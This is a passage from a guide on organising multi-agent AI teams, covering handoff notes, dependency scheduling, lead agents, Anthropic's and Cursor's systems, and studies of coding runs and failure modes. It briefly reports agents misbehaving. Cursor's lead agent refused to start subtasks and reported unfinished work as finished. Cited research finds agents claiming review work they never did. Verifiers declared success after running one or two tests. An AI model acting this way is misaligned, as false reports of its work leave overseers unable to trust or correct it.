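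Liu tried telling agents to revise the inherited note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but this barely helped. Raising the note's length limit to 1,500 characters lifted the score from 1.65 to 3.83, because a longer note has room for raw observations.

On the 13 games that the single agent solved within two lives, the chain lost only 0.03 marks. A handoff is therefore safest after a subtask is finished. If an agent has to stop halfway, the next summary should be written from the full log. The games are artificial and 300 characters is very short, so the size of the loss won't carry over to ordinary work, but any system that keeps updating one running summary has the same weakness.

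### Passing on files, notes or the full history

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested handoffs on real software bugs. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks, such as after its first edit or first test result. A successor then continued from the same files, with either no other information, the full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The note listed the changed files, the test evidence, what remained uncertain, what to verify, and what might need undoing.

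The first agent always ran on a Qwen model. The table gives results for successors running on Qwen and on a smaller model, Devstral. Event counts are medians, where an event is one action or one tool result.

| Passed on with the files | Solved, Qwen | Events, Qwen | Solved, Devstral | Events, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 |
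| Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 |

Any record of the earlier work saved the successor a lot of effort, because without one it had to work out why files had changed and run the same tests again. Records had a smaller effect on the number of bugs solved, and for Qwen only the full log produced a statistically significant gain. The percentages also overstate how well the handoffs worked, because the code was already correct at 61 of the 181 points. At the 110 points where work remained, successors solved 14% to 24% with files alone and 24% to 28% with the best kind of handoff, depending on the model.

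With the full log, the first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, about nine times as long as with either kind of note, and after a long job the log would not fit. The two notes performed about equally well, so the structured one's main advantage is that software can check whether every field is filled in. It would be sensible to pass on the files and a structured note, and to keep the full log where the successor can search it, though neither Liu nor KC and Budathoki tested this combination.

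Notes can also mislead. On unfinished tasks, successors running on a third model, Gemma, did slightly worse with notes than with files alone. KC and Budathoki suggest that a note may omit crucial evidence or that the successor may trust it too much. Their prompts already told successors to treat the handoff as historical evidence and verify it, an instruction worth copying.

### When a fresh context is worth the handoff

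If handoffs always lose something, splitting a chain between agents is worthwhile only when it brings some benefit. On the account task, the benefit was a short context. The single agent made errors on 2.7% of transactions while its context was under 2,000 tokens, and on 71% once it passed 36,000. The table shows the share of accounts with exactly the right final balance.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
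|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen also derive how many steps each agent should do in a long chain:

m* = √(2h / (λk))

Here h is the cost of one handoff, k the number of tokens each step adds to the context, and λ how much each extra token raises the cost of a step. Both costs are measured as losses in the logarithm of the chance of success. On this task, h was about 0.036, which means that each handoff lowered the chance of success by about 3.5%. With k at 398 and λ at 0.000008,

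m* = √(0.072 / 0.0032) ≈ 4.8

So a handoff every five transactions was about right. The estimate of h is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The model was also small and ran at a low reasoning setting. If a model's errors rose a hundred times more slowly, the same formula would give a handoff about every 48 steps. This helps reconcile the result with Tran and Kiela's, where a single agent usually matched or beat teams on short questions that never filled its context.

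### Restarting one agent with an empty conversation

A sequential design can use the same agent throughout and periodically clear its conversation. Lyu and colleagues tested this on three hard ProgramBench tasks with two generations of models, for six comparisons. They started from code that a single agent had written over 8 to 12 hours, by which point progress had slowed. One copy continued the old session, in which the software automatically compressed the conversation as it grew. The other went to a series of fresh sessions. A new session began every three hours with an empty conversation and the files left by the previous one.

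The fresh chain led over the first hour in all six comparisons. At the end, it was clearly ahead only with GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, a program that displays differences between files. The final scores in the other five comparisons were close.

The logs for delta suggest why the old session was stuck. It spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual and tested many other features. Within half an hour, they passed 10 to 20 more of the roughly 950 tests, a gain of 1 to 2 percentage points.

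Starting a new team from the same code raised the score sooner than the fresh chain did, but cost 1.3 to 5 times as much. At equal cost, the team did no better than the chain. When progress has stalled, restarting is therefore a cheap option to try before adding subagents. Each comparison rests on one or two runs, and all of them begin from stalled code, so they don't support restarting an agent that is still making steady progress.

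### Waiting between stages

Users wait longest for a chain because its running time is the sum of all its steps. In Kulkarni and Kulkarni's test on financial filings, the chain took nearly twice as long as the parallel design. Layered stages save some of that time by running independent subtasks in parallel, but each stage takes as long as its slowest subtask.

Suppose a job consists of two separate chains of subtasks. The first has a 10-minute subtask followed by a 40-minute one, and the second has a 40-minute subtask followed by a 10-minute one.

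| | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Chain B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Length of strict stage | 40 | 40 | 80 |

In this example, two agents each work through a chain of two subtasks. Chain A's subtasks take 10 and then 40 minutes, and chain B's take 40 and then 10. With strict stages, the agent on chain A waits 30 minutes in the first stage, the agent on chain B waits 30 minutes in the second, and the job takes 80 minutes. If each subtask starts as soon as its own inputs are ready, the same two agents finish both chains in 50 minutes. The job then takes only as long as the critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent subtasks, rather than the sum of the longest subtask in each stage.

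Larger stages are more likely to include a slow agent. If each agent has a one in ten chance of getting stuck, a stage of eight has a 57% chance of waiting for at least one. But strict stages add no delay when the next subtask needs all the earlier results. In the supplier task, the comparison can't start without all three reports, so removing the stages would save no time.

### Starting each subtask when its inputs are ready

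In dependency-driven scheduling, the software keeps a list of unfinished subtasks and marks each one as ready once everything it depends on is complete. Any free agent can then take a ready subtask, which removes needless waiting. Claude Code's agent teams use a version of this method. LLMCompiler (2024) was an early example for language models. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running function calls in parallel within a single agent.

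If there are fewer agents than ready subtasks, the order of the subtasks also affects the finish time. Suppose two agents work on the supplier task and take suppliers A and B first, once the criteria are ready at minute 10. Both agents are busy until minute 30, so the research on supplier C runs from minute 30 to minute 70. The comparison and the writing take another 20 minutes, and the recommendation is ready at minute 90 instead of 70. Starting with the subtask that has the longest remaining path avoids this delay.

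Even a bad order can do only limited damage. The mathematician Ronald Graham studied this kind of scheduling in 1966. If no agent sits idle while a subtask is ready, s agents finish in at most

T ≤ δ + (W − δ)/s

where W is the total work and δ the length of the critical path. For two agents on the supplier task, that is 70 + 40/2 = 90 minutes, so starting with A and B was the worst possible order. The limit leaves out the time that handoffs take.

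### Dividing a code project along its dependency graph

Yang and colleagues combine this kind of scheduling with a method for deciding which agent writes which files. Their system, Co-Coder, builds software projects from written requirements:

1. A model lists the planned files, what each one defines and which others it imports. The imports become the arrows of the dependency graph.
2. Co-Coder estimates the coupling between files from the names they share, giving more weight to a file that defines a name than to one that only uses it.
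3. It sets aside files that many others import, such as shared constants, so that each has its own agent. Files that import many others go together to one agent, which integrates the parts.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the remaining files into closely connected groups, one per agent. If several files in a group wait for the same file and nothing else in the group needs them, Co-Coder moves them to separate agents.
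5. Each file becomes ready when the files it imports are complete. At the end, a lead agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent that wrote the faulty file.

The aim is to minimize

T = W(P) + α × C(P)

where P is the division into groups, W(P) the length of the critical path once each agent works through its files in turn, C(P) the total coupling between files in different groups, and α the weight on that coupling. Larger groups need fewer handoffs but leave more work for one agent to do in sequence.

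Moving a file to its own agent saves time only if the file is on the critical path. Otherwise, as with supplier A, the move adds a handoff and saves no time. Yang and colleagues argue that the move is worthwhile whenever the handoff takes less time than writing the file, but this leaves out the critical path condition.

They tested Co-Coder on 10 small projects from DevEval and 18 larger ones from CodeProjectEval, with the model GPT-5 mini throughout.

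| Arrangement | DevEval: tests passed | Seconds | Cost | CodeProjectEval: tests passed | Seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 800 | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 | $1.03 |
| One agent per file, all at once | 57.7% | 806 | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 54.1% | 536 | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 | $0.67 |

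Co-Coder was better, faster and cheaper than the single agent on both benchmarks, which is unusual for a team. The lower cost probably comes from shorter contexts, since an agent rereads its whole context at every step. On the 100-transaction accounts, a single agent read ten times as many tokens as the chain of fresh agents.

The comparison with one agent per file is the most useful because both teams worked from the same list of files. On the larger projects, grouping the files and respecting the imports raised the pass rate by 11 points at less than half the cost. The team's advantage over the single agent also tended to be larger on projects with more imports per file. A team can therefore suit a strongly coupled project if the most closely coupled files go to the same agent.

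The gains in quality are less certain than the gains in speed. On DevEval, two projects with 7 and 10 tests account for about three quarters of the improvement over one agent. Co-Coder's final round of repairs may also explain part of that improvement. The Claude Code figures are weak evidence against agent teams because they come from runs with another company's small model. On one project, the team averaged two minutes, spent two cents and passed no tests, so it probably stopped early. Co-Coder itself passed only a third of the tests on the larger projects. It would help less with a frontier model that handles long contexts better. If almost every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and the work becomes sequential again.

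### What a check between stages is worth

A check takes time on every run but saves time only on runs that would otherwise have failed. Suppose each of the ten steps takes 10 minutes and each check takes 2. The checks add 20 minutes, and repeating the steps where they catch an error adds an average of 4 more (10 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 10).

| | Minutes per run | Success | Minutes per success |
|---|---|---|---|
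| No checks | 100 | 60% | 167 |
| A check after each step | 124 | 90% | 137 |

The last column assumes that someone notices a failed run at the end and starts again. If so, the checks save time as long as each takes less than about 4.7 minutes. If nobody would notice the failure, the checks are worth more, because without them the team would deliver wrong work 40% of the time.

In a layered run, checking a whole stage at once can bring back the waiting that dependency-driven scheduling removes. Checking each output as soon as it is finished is faster, and a check needs to wait for other outputs only when it has to compare them, as with the suppliers' prices. The next subtask can also start while a slow check runs, if the builder accepts that some of its work will be wasted.

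The largest uncertainty is how many errors a check catches. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 cases in which an agent in a team's long run broke code that other features relied on. In 14 of them, the agent tested its program afterwards, but none of its tests used an input that the change had broken. A builder can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in finished outputs and counting how many the check finds. If it finds two in five errors instead of four in five, the ten-step job succeeds 74% of the time, even if every repair works. New test inputs will probably help more than rerunning the old ones.

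## Running subtasks under a lead agent

A chain or a layered team follows a plan set before the work begins. A lead agent can change the plan during the run, which helps when an early result changes what the later subtasks should be. But every subagent then depends on the lead agent's understanding of the job.

### The lead's loop

A lead agent repeats four actions until the job is done:

1. Divide the work. The lead reads the request, looks briefly at the material and lists the subtasks with their dependencies. It saves this plan in a file, so that the plan survives if the software has to cut the lead's context.
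2. Assign the subtasks whose inputs exist, with a written assignment for each subagent.
3. Monitor the subagents, answer their questions, and redirect or stop any that have gone wrong.
4. Reconcile the reports. The lead checks each report against its assignment, looks for contradictions between reports, and updates the plan before assigning anything else.

If supplier C turns out to get all its parts from supplier A, a lead agent can drop C and start research on a fourth supplier. A layered run would still compare all three as if they were separate options.

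How closely a lead can monitor its subagents depends on its tools. In the simplest design in Schmid's *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, the lead calls a subagent like any other tool and gets back a single result. It can't check progress, send further instructions or cancel, so it discovers a misunderstanding only when the result arrives. Subtasks should be short in this design, because a misunderstanding can waste a whole subtask. A second design has separate tools for starting subagents and waiting for them, so the lead can do other work in between.

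### What to put in an assignment

A new subagent usually hasn't seen the lead's conversation, so it has to guess whatever the assignment leaves out. For supplier C, a good assignment might contain:

- The goal: find out whether C can deliver 5,000 units a quarter, and at what price, for a comparison with A and B.
- The boundaries: cover only C, don't recommend anyone, and stop after 40 minutes.
- The sources this subagent owns: C's website, price list and company filings. Other subagents cover A and B.
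- The form of the output: the shared template, with prices per unit in euros before tax and a link for each figure.
- A test: every figure must appear on the linked page, and every empty field needs a reason.

A lead agent's instructions can easily leave out the boundaries between subtasks. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* (2025), early lead agents in Anthropic's research system gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated work on supply chains in 2025. Near-identical searches in two subagents' logs suggest this problem. Telling each subagent what the others are covering should fix it.

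In coding tasks, each subagent owns files instead of sources. Lyu and colleagues told the lead in their longest runs to give each subagent its files, the behaviour to reproduce and a way to verify it. Each subagent had to test its own part before reporting, and no two could write the same file.

The test also has to specify how much checking is enough. In *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic warns of verifiers that run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It recommends requiring the full test suite and adding inputs that the program should reject.

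### Anthropic's research system

The best-known lead-agent system is behind Claude's Research feature. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 that plans the research and starts subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings. If the lead decides it needs more research, it can start more subagents or change its strategy. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

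On Anthropic's internal evaluation, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. That is a relative gain, and the post gives no absolute scores, so the single agent and the team could have scored, for example, 30% and 57%, or 50% and 95%. One task was to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. This task divides unusually well because research on one company's board doesn't depend on research on another's.

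Anthropic thinks such teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. But the 90.2% figure came from a different evaluation, and a correlation across runs doesn't show how much one agent would gain from a larger token budget.

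The post says that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. It reports no comparison at equal token budgets. Tran and Kiela's tests suggest that some of the team's gain would disappear in such a comparison, though probably less for search than for closed questions.

Prompts may matter as much as the use of a team. ZenML gives the example of one prompt change early in development raising success from 30% to 80%, a larger relative gain than 90.2%. The comparison with one agent is therefore fair only if the engineers tuned that agent's prompt as carefully as the team's.

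### How many subagents to start, and how long to wait

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, his notes on the research system, quotes the company's list of early errors, which included starting 50 subagents for a simple query. The engineers responded by putting numbers in the lead's prompt. ZenML reports these rules:

| Query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
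| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | Not stated |

A builder can spot subtasks that didn't need delegating by comparing the length of each assignment and report with the amount of work the subagent did. If a subagent made only two tool calls, the lead could probably have made them itself. The numbers above suit web research, and other kinds of work will need their own.

Running three to five subagents in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. That figure compares the system with its own sequential version, not with a single agent.

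Anthropic's lead agent had to wait for a whole set of subagents to finish before it could continue, and it couldn't redirect any of them in the meantime. Anthropic considered letting the lead act on each report as it arrived, but this makes it harder to combine results, keep every agent's information consistent and stop errors from spreading.

### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, now offers several ways around that wait. The company's *Run agents in parallel* describes subagents that work in the background and experimental agent teams. A lead can also hand the plan to a script, which runs many subagents and cross-checks their results. The script suits a 500-file migration, for example, where the lead would otherwise have to coordinate hundreds of similar steps one turn at a time. The Research feature is separate from Claude Code and may still wait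 for its subagents.

Another command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents. Each subagent works in a separate copy of the project and proposes its own change for review. Agent teams don't get separate copies automatically, so the lead has to assign each teammate different files.

Anthropic has also become more cautious about when to use a team. In 2025, it called multi-agent systems a vital way to scale performance once models are intelligent enough. Its later guidance advises starting with a single agent, and its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* recommends using the simplest pattern that could work and changing it only after seeing where it performs poorly.

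In its later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic more clearly advises dividing work by the context each part needs, and warns against dividing it by type. In one experiment, it gave planning, implementation, testing and review to separate agents, which used more tokens on coordination than on the work. An agent that writes a feature should therefore also write its tests. A verifier can be a separate agent if it can test the finished product without knowing how it was built. Anthropic adds that stronger lead agents can increasingly check subagents' work themselves.

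### From locks to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, arrived at a lead-agent design after trying several others. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases*, both by Lin, describe how the company tried to build a web browser with hundreds of agents.

Cursor's first team had no lead. Agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then removed the lock and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for the hard parts.

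Equal agents don't always fail this way. Carlini's 16 agents recorded each claim in its own small file, so claiming one task didn't block the others. The failing tests also gave those agents a ready supply of bounded tasks, whereas somebody had to divide the browser into tasks first.

Cursor next tried a planner that wrote the whole plan, an executor that managed the workers, and a judge that decided whether to run another round. The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan couldn't adapt to what workers discovered. The company then merged planning into the executor, which became a single lead agent that ran continuously. This lead began to pause at random, do the work itself, refuse to start more than a few subtasks, and report that the work was finished when it wasn't. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once, since it had to plan, explore, assign, review, edit, merge and judge.

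In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can give part of its scope to a subplanner, which can do the same. Workers take individual tasks, work on their own copies of the project and don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, its planner receives a handoff that includes concerns, findings and departures from the assignment. A planner that had treated its work as finished can then resume planning.

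This system ran for a week without intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour. Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

Lin also found that requiring every commit to be free of errors slowed the team almost to a stop, because many agents rushed to fix the same small fault. Cursor accepted a low, steady error rate and suggests keeping a separate version for release that is regularly repaired. This may suit hundreds of workers on loosely connected code. In a small team whose next subtask depends directly on the last, an uncaught error does much more harm, and checking each result takes less time.

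Cursor's experience is good evidence that a lead can have too many responsibilities. It is weaker evidence for the final hierarchy, because the company also changed models and rewrote the agents' instructions, and it doesn't report a comparison with a single agent on the same budget. The browser's quality is also uncertain. Cursor didn't intend it for outside use and expected imperfect code.

### Deeper hierarchies and teams without a lead

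Subplanners let a team grow without making one agent read every report. If each planner reads reports from ten agents, a root planner with ten subplanners can direct 100 workers. But a worker's finding then passes through two summaries before it reaches the root. If each summary keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the root 64% of the time, or 51% with one more layer.

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that a later Cursor system reached 1,000 commits per second with the same separation between planners and workers. Cursor attributes the system's ability to scale more to giving planners and workers separate contexts than to parallel work. But commits measure activity, and a team can produce many by repeatedly correcting its own mistakes.

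Lyu and colleagues cite *Rethinking Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that neither adding agents nor adding layers of recursion consistently improves outcomes. They also cite *Agensh* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a coding system without a lead, which mentions scaling to 1,024 agents in its title. Whether very large teams should have a lead or work as equals is therefore still an open question. For an ordinary team, a second layer is worth testing when the lead can no longer keep up with the agents that report to it.

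### Three hard programs over many hours

The most detailed evidence on lead-agent coding comes from the extended runs in Lyu and colleagues' study. The runs covered three hard ProgramBench tasks: the file-comparison program delta, the compiler solar, and lightningcss, which compresses style sheets for websites. Whenever an agent stopped, the software prompted it to continue until the time budget ran out. The lead also had instructions to make aggressive use of subagents, up to a limit of 20. The table gives the final results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

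| Program | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost, one agent | Cost, team | Hours, one agent | Hours, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 75.2% | 91.5% | $260 | $1,201 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| lightningcss | 77.1% | 77.7% | $435 | $269 | 18.2 | 4.0 |
| solar | 66.4% | 46.0% | $128 | $73 | 8.4 | 4.0 |

On delta, the single agent was slightly ahead until each setup had spent about $100. By $260, the team had reached 84.0% and the single agent 75.2%. The single agent had gained only half a point in its last eight hours, so more time in the same session would probably have added little.

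Within an hour, the team had compared 74 of delta's 85 features with the original program, while the single agent had compared 31. The team passed 18 of the 20 hidden tests on merge conflicts. The single agent passed 5, having mostly tried the bundled example files, which contain one ordinary conflict. The team also split its code into 22 files, while the single agent put all 7,728 lines in one.

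Part of the team's advantage might come from the instruction to split the work into modules and test each one. Lyu and colleagues checked this by giving a single agent the same instruction. After four hours it averaged 57.6%, compared with 54.1% without the instruction and 67.9% for the team, so the instruction explains at most about a quarter of the difference.

The gain on Delta is probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose it for having the largest gain from subagents at the time. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team beat one continuous session by 10.3 points at equal cost. But two chains of fresh single-agent sessions reached 91.7% and 89.3% at $153, compared with 90.1% for the team at the same cost. With the newer model, starting with a fresh context therefore helped about as much as using a team.

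The solar run is poor evidence against subagents, although the team finished 20 points behind. Its subagents made no tool calls between minutes 18 and 139 and never handed finished code to the lead, so the lead was effectively working alone for most of the run. Two more team runs scored 54% and 57%, still below the single agent's 63% to 65% late in its run, so the team did perform somewhat worse with this model.

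Other models had different results on solar. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team led 85.4% to 73.0% after four hours, but the single agent finished 6.7 points ahead once it had spent as much as the team, which took 20 hours. With Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the team scored 91.5% and the single agent 81.3%, at 1.6 times the cost. Most of these results come from single runs.

Better feedback can also remove the team's advantage over a single agent. On sqlparse, a library from the NL2Repo benchmark, the team scored 82.0% and the single agent 71.5%. When Lyu and colleagues gave both setups 93 of the 461 tests, the single agent scored 86.7% on the remaining tests and two team runs scored 86.1% and 87.0%. If real tests are available, it makes sense to supply them before adding subagents.

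### Edits that break other features

Many of the sharp drops in these runs came from what Lyu and colleagues call a coupling break. An agent changes code that every input passes through, often by adding an error check, and the new code then rejects valid inputs that other features need.

Coupled code caused breaks in single-agent runs as well as team runs. Among the breaks whose cause the researchers could identify, 15 of 22 (68%) in team runs and 15 of 27 (56%) in single-agent runs were coupling breaks. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

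Teams lost more working features than single agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams permanently lost 14.4 passing tests per hour, compared with 1.4 for single agents. But teams spent about five times as much per hour in the three runs above, so the gap per dollar is probably closer to two to one. Two of 30 extended team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs.

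The lead agent was often responsible for broken code. Only 6 of the 15 coupling breaks in team runs came from editing or calling a subagent's code. In a separate count over 70 runs, Lyu and colleagues found 12 cases in which the lead edited a subagent's module and at least five passing tests then failed. Those edits broke 197 tests, 108 of which never passed again.

A lead that wants to change a module owned by a subagent should send the change to that subagent, or at least run the subagent's tests afterwards. Code that every feature uses also needs one owner, and every change to it should be tested on new inputs from several features. Stored inputs aren't enough, because in 11 of 30 periods when tests failed and kept failing, an agent reran a large stored set and found no problem.

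### The interface nobody owned

The clearest case of a gap between two agents' work comes from lua, an interpreter for a small programming language. The lead wrote the interpreter's core and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. The libraries for debugging and for coroutines (functions that can pause and resume) need access to the core's call stack, its record of which functions are running, but no agent provided that access.

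The team finished at 90.1% after two hours, and a single agent reached 94.5% in four. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 needed the call stack. The team might have found the gap with more time, and each setup was run only once. But it is still clear from the failed tests that no agent was responsible for how the libraries connected to the core, even though every library had been assigned.

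The lead can prevent this when it divides the work. For every arrow between subtasks that belong to different agents, the plan should contain three things:

1. An owner, normally the agent whose code provides the function or data.
2. The exact interface, with names, inputs and outputs, copied into both assignments.
3. A test that uses both parts together. The agent that depends on the interface should write it, because that agent knows what it needs.

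For lua, the test could pause a coroutine inside a nested function call and resume it. That test would have failed the first time the core and the library ran together. Another possible solution is to apply the grouping step in the rule that follows every arrow. Work passes back and forth between the core and these two libraries, so one agent should write all three. The other seven libraries could stay with subagents.

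Assigning an owner isn't enough if the subagents on each side of an interface understand it differently. With GPT-6.1 Sol on solar, one subagent called another's module with an argument it didn't accept. This broke 34 tests, and a third subagent fixed the mistake 80 minutes later. A shared interface definition and an early joint test would probably have caught it much sooner.

### A full context and missing evidence

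Subagents' reports can quickly fill a lead's context. If 20 subagents each send 2,000 tokens in each of five rounds, the reports alone take up 200,000 tokens, the context limit in Anthropic's original research system. The lead may then repeat an assignment, forget an earlier decision or declare the work finished too early. Cursor's overloaded lead did some of these things, though Lin attributes this to its many roles as well as its context.

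Lin recommends that agents keep their notes in a file and rewrite it often instead of adding to it. The lead can also ask for shorter reports or hand part of the job to a subplanner. If the lead's context is already cluttered, a new lead session can continue from the saved plan.

Shorter reports may also leave out the evidence the lead needs to settle a contradiction. According to ZenML, Anthropic solves this by letting subagents save their full output as files and send the lead only a reference. For supplier C, the lead would receive the price and a link to the saved price list. If A's and C's prices look inconsistent, the lead can open both lists without asking for the research to be repeated.

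Signs of this failure include claims that nobody can trace to a source and repeat requests for work that a subagent has already done. In Agha and Miqdad's study, the lead agent repeatedly asked for the same analysis after failing to pass the first one on. The lead agent should check the log before accepting that a test ran. Lyu and colleagues cite research that found that agents claim in their final reports to have done review work that doesn't appear in their records.

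### When one agent fails

A faulty subagent can ruin its own part and sometimes much more. The subagent module that slowed down quinn, for example, affected 91 tests. In a run on delta, the lead merged a subagent's change into a 7,455-line file and left conflict markers in the code. The program had been passing 747 tests, but after the merge it no longer built and scored zero. The lead should have caught the failure by building the program after the merge.

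A fault in the lead agent usually affects more of the team's work than a fault in another agent, because the lead edits shared code and decides what everyone else does. Across 12 team runs, Lyu and colleagues found 30 periods in which tests failed and stayed broken. In 24 of them, only the lead was writing code, and those 24 accounted for 386 of the 454 lost tests. The lead may have done most of the editing, so this doesn't prove that leads make more mistakes per edit.

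A lead can also stop too early. On solar, the lead made no tool calls after minute 141, with 99 minutes of the budget left, and the code soon stopped changing. In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, four runs ended while subagents were still working, because the lead had finished its turn. Lyu and colleagues had to resume those runs from where they had stopped.

The repair has to come from outside the lead. Software can watch for a long silence, check whether subagents are still running, and start a new lead from the saved plan and files. ZenML describes a similar precaution in Anthropic's research system, which resumes from where an error occurred so that users don't have to start again.

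These incidents come from ordinary runs, and they don't measure how often a team survives a fault. A builder can measure that for a particular system by causing faults on purpose. One test is to change a price in a subagent's report and see whether the lead notices that it no longer matches the linked source. Another is to stop the lead halfway through and see whether a new one can finish the job using only what the first saved.

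## Finding the cause of a failure and changing the topology

A team can fail because its topology is wrong, a model is too weak, a prompt is unclear, a tool is broken or the test that scores the work is faulty. Only the first cause calls for a new topology, and the final output rarely shows which cause is responsible. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating agent teams, reports that failed runs often finish without an error message. The builder therefore has to read the trace, the full log of what each agent received, wrote and did.

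### What the agent had in its context

The test is worth checking first, because a faulty test can fail a correct solution. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a judge that runs the code to separate defects like this from real agent failures on a software benchmark. Its best version reached a kappa of 0.83 with human annotators, compared with 0.93 between the annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker models attributed too many failures to task defects, so it's worth checking by hand some of the failures that a weaker judge attributes to the task.

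If the test is sound, a developer can look for the cause by finding the earliest mistake that no later step repaired and checking what the agent had in its context when it made that mistake.

| What the trace shows | Likely cause | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions and all the facts, but a wrong decision | Model | Use a stronger model |
| Vague or contradictory instructions | Prompt | Rewrite the instructions |
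| An error or wrong data from a tool | Tool | Paste in the correct result |
| A needed fact that another agent had, or that didn't exist yet | Handoff or topology | Add the fact |

In a replay, the builder restores the run to the point just before the mistake, changes one thing and lets the run continue. *AgenTracer* uses a version of this, called counterfactual replay, to find the faulty step in failed runs. The builder should replay the step unchanged a few times, since the agent might have got it right on a second attempt anyway.

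For failures in the last row, a fuller handoff may be enough if the fact existed and the lead didn't pass it on, as in the unit-test experiment. The topology is the cause if a subtask started before its input existed, if two agents made the same decision separately, or if no agent could compare the outputs.

The next step is to change only the topology and rerun the tasks with the same models, tools, subtask descriptions and budget. Some instructions also have to change, because an agent that now receives a report needs instructions for using it. Any other improvement in wording should also be made to the old topology's instructions, or its effect will be mistaken for an effect of the new topology.

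### Fourteen failure modes

The best-known list of what goes wrong in agent teams comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts worked through 150 traces and built the categories from what they found. To test the categories, three annotators separately labelled a sample of five of these traces in each round and revised the definitions where they disagreed, until they reached a kappa of 0.88:

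κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone gave 80% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean agreement on about 98% of labels. But the kappa of 0.88 comes from very small samples, and annotators who hadn't helped to write the definitions would probably agree less.

The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. A language model labelled them, with a kappa of 0.77 for agreement with human labels. The shares below are of all recorded failures.

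| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of history | Recent context disappears | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of when to stop | Work continues past the stopping point | 12.4% |
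| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no reason | 2.2% |
| | No request for clarification | An agent guesses instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Withheld information | An agent keeps back what another needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another sent | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% |
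| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | Work ends before the goal is met | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete check | Errors pass unexamined | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect check | A check approves wrong work | 9.1% |

Only two of the 14 failure modes, withheld information and ignored input, clearly require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the failures. A single agent can also repeat steps, drift off task or stop too early. Because all the traces come from teams, the percentages don't show how many of the failures teamwork caused.

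### Which failures a new topology can address

Changing the topology is most promising for failures in the verification group. A designer can add a check to a chain that lacks one, or add a loop that sends faulty work back. But an incorrect check needs better tests, and a second reviewer using the same tests may approve the same error.

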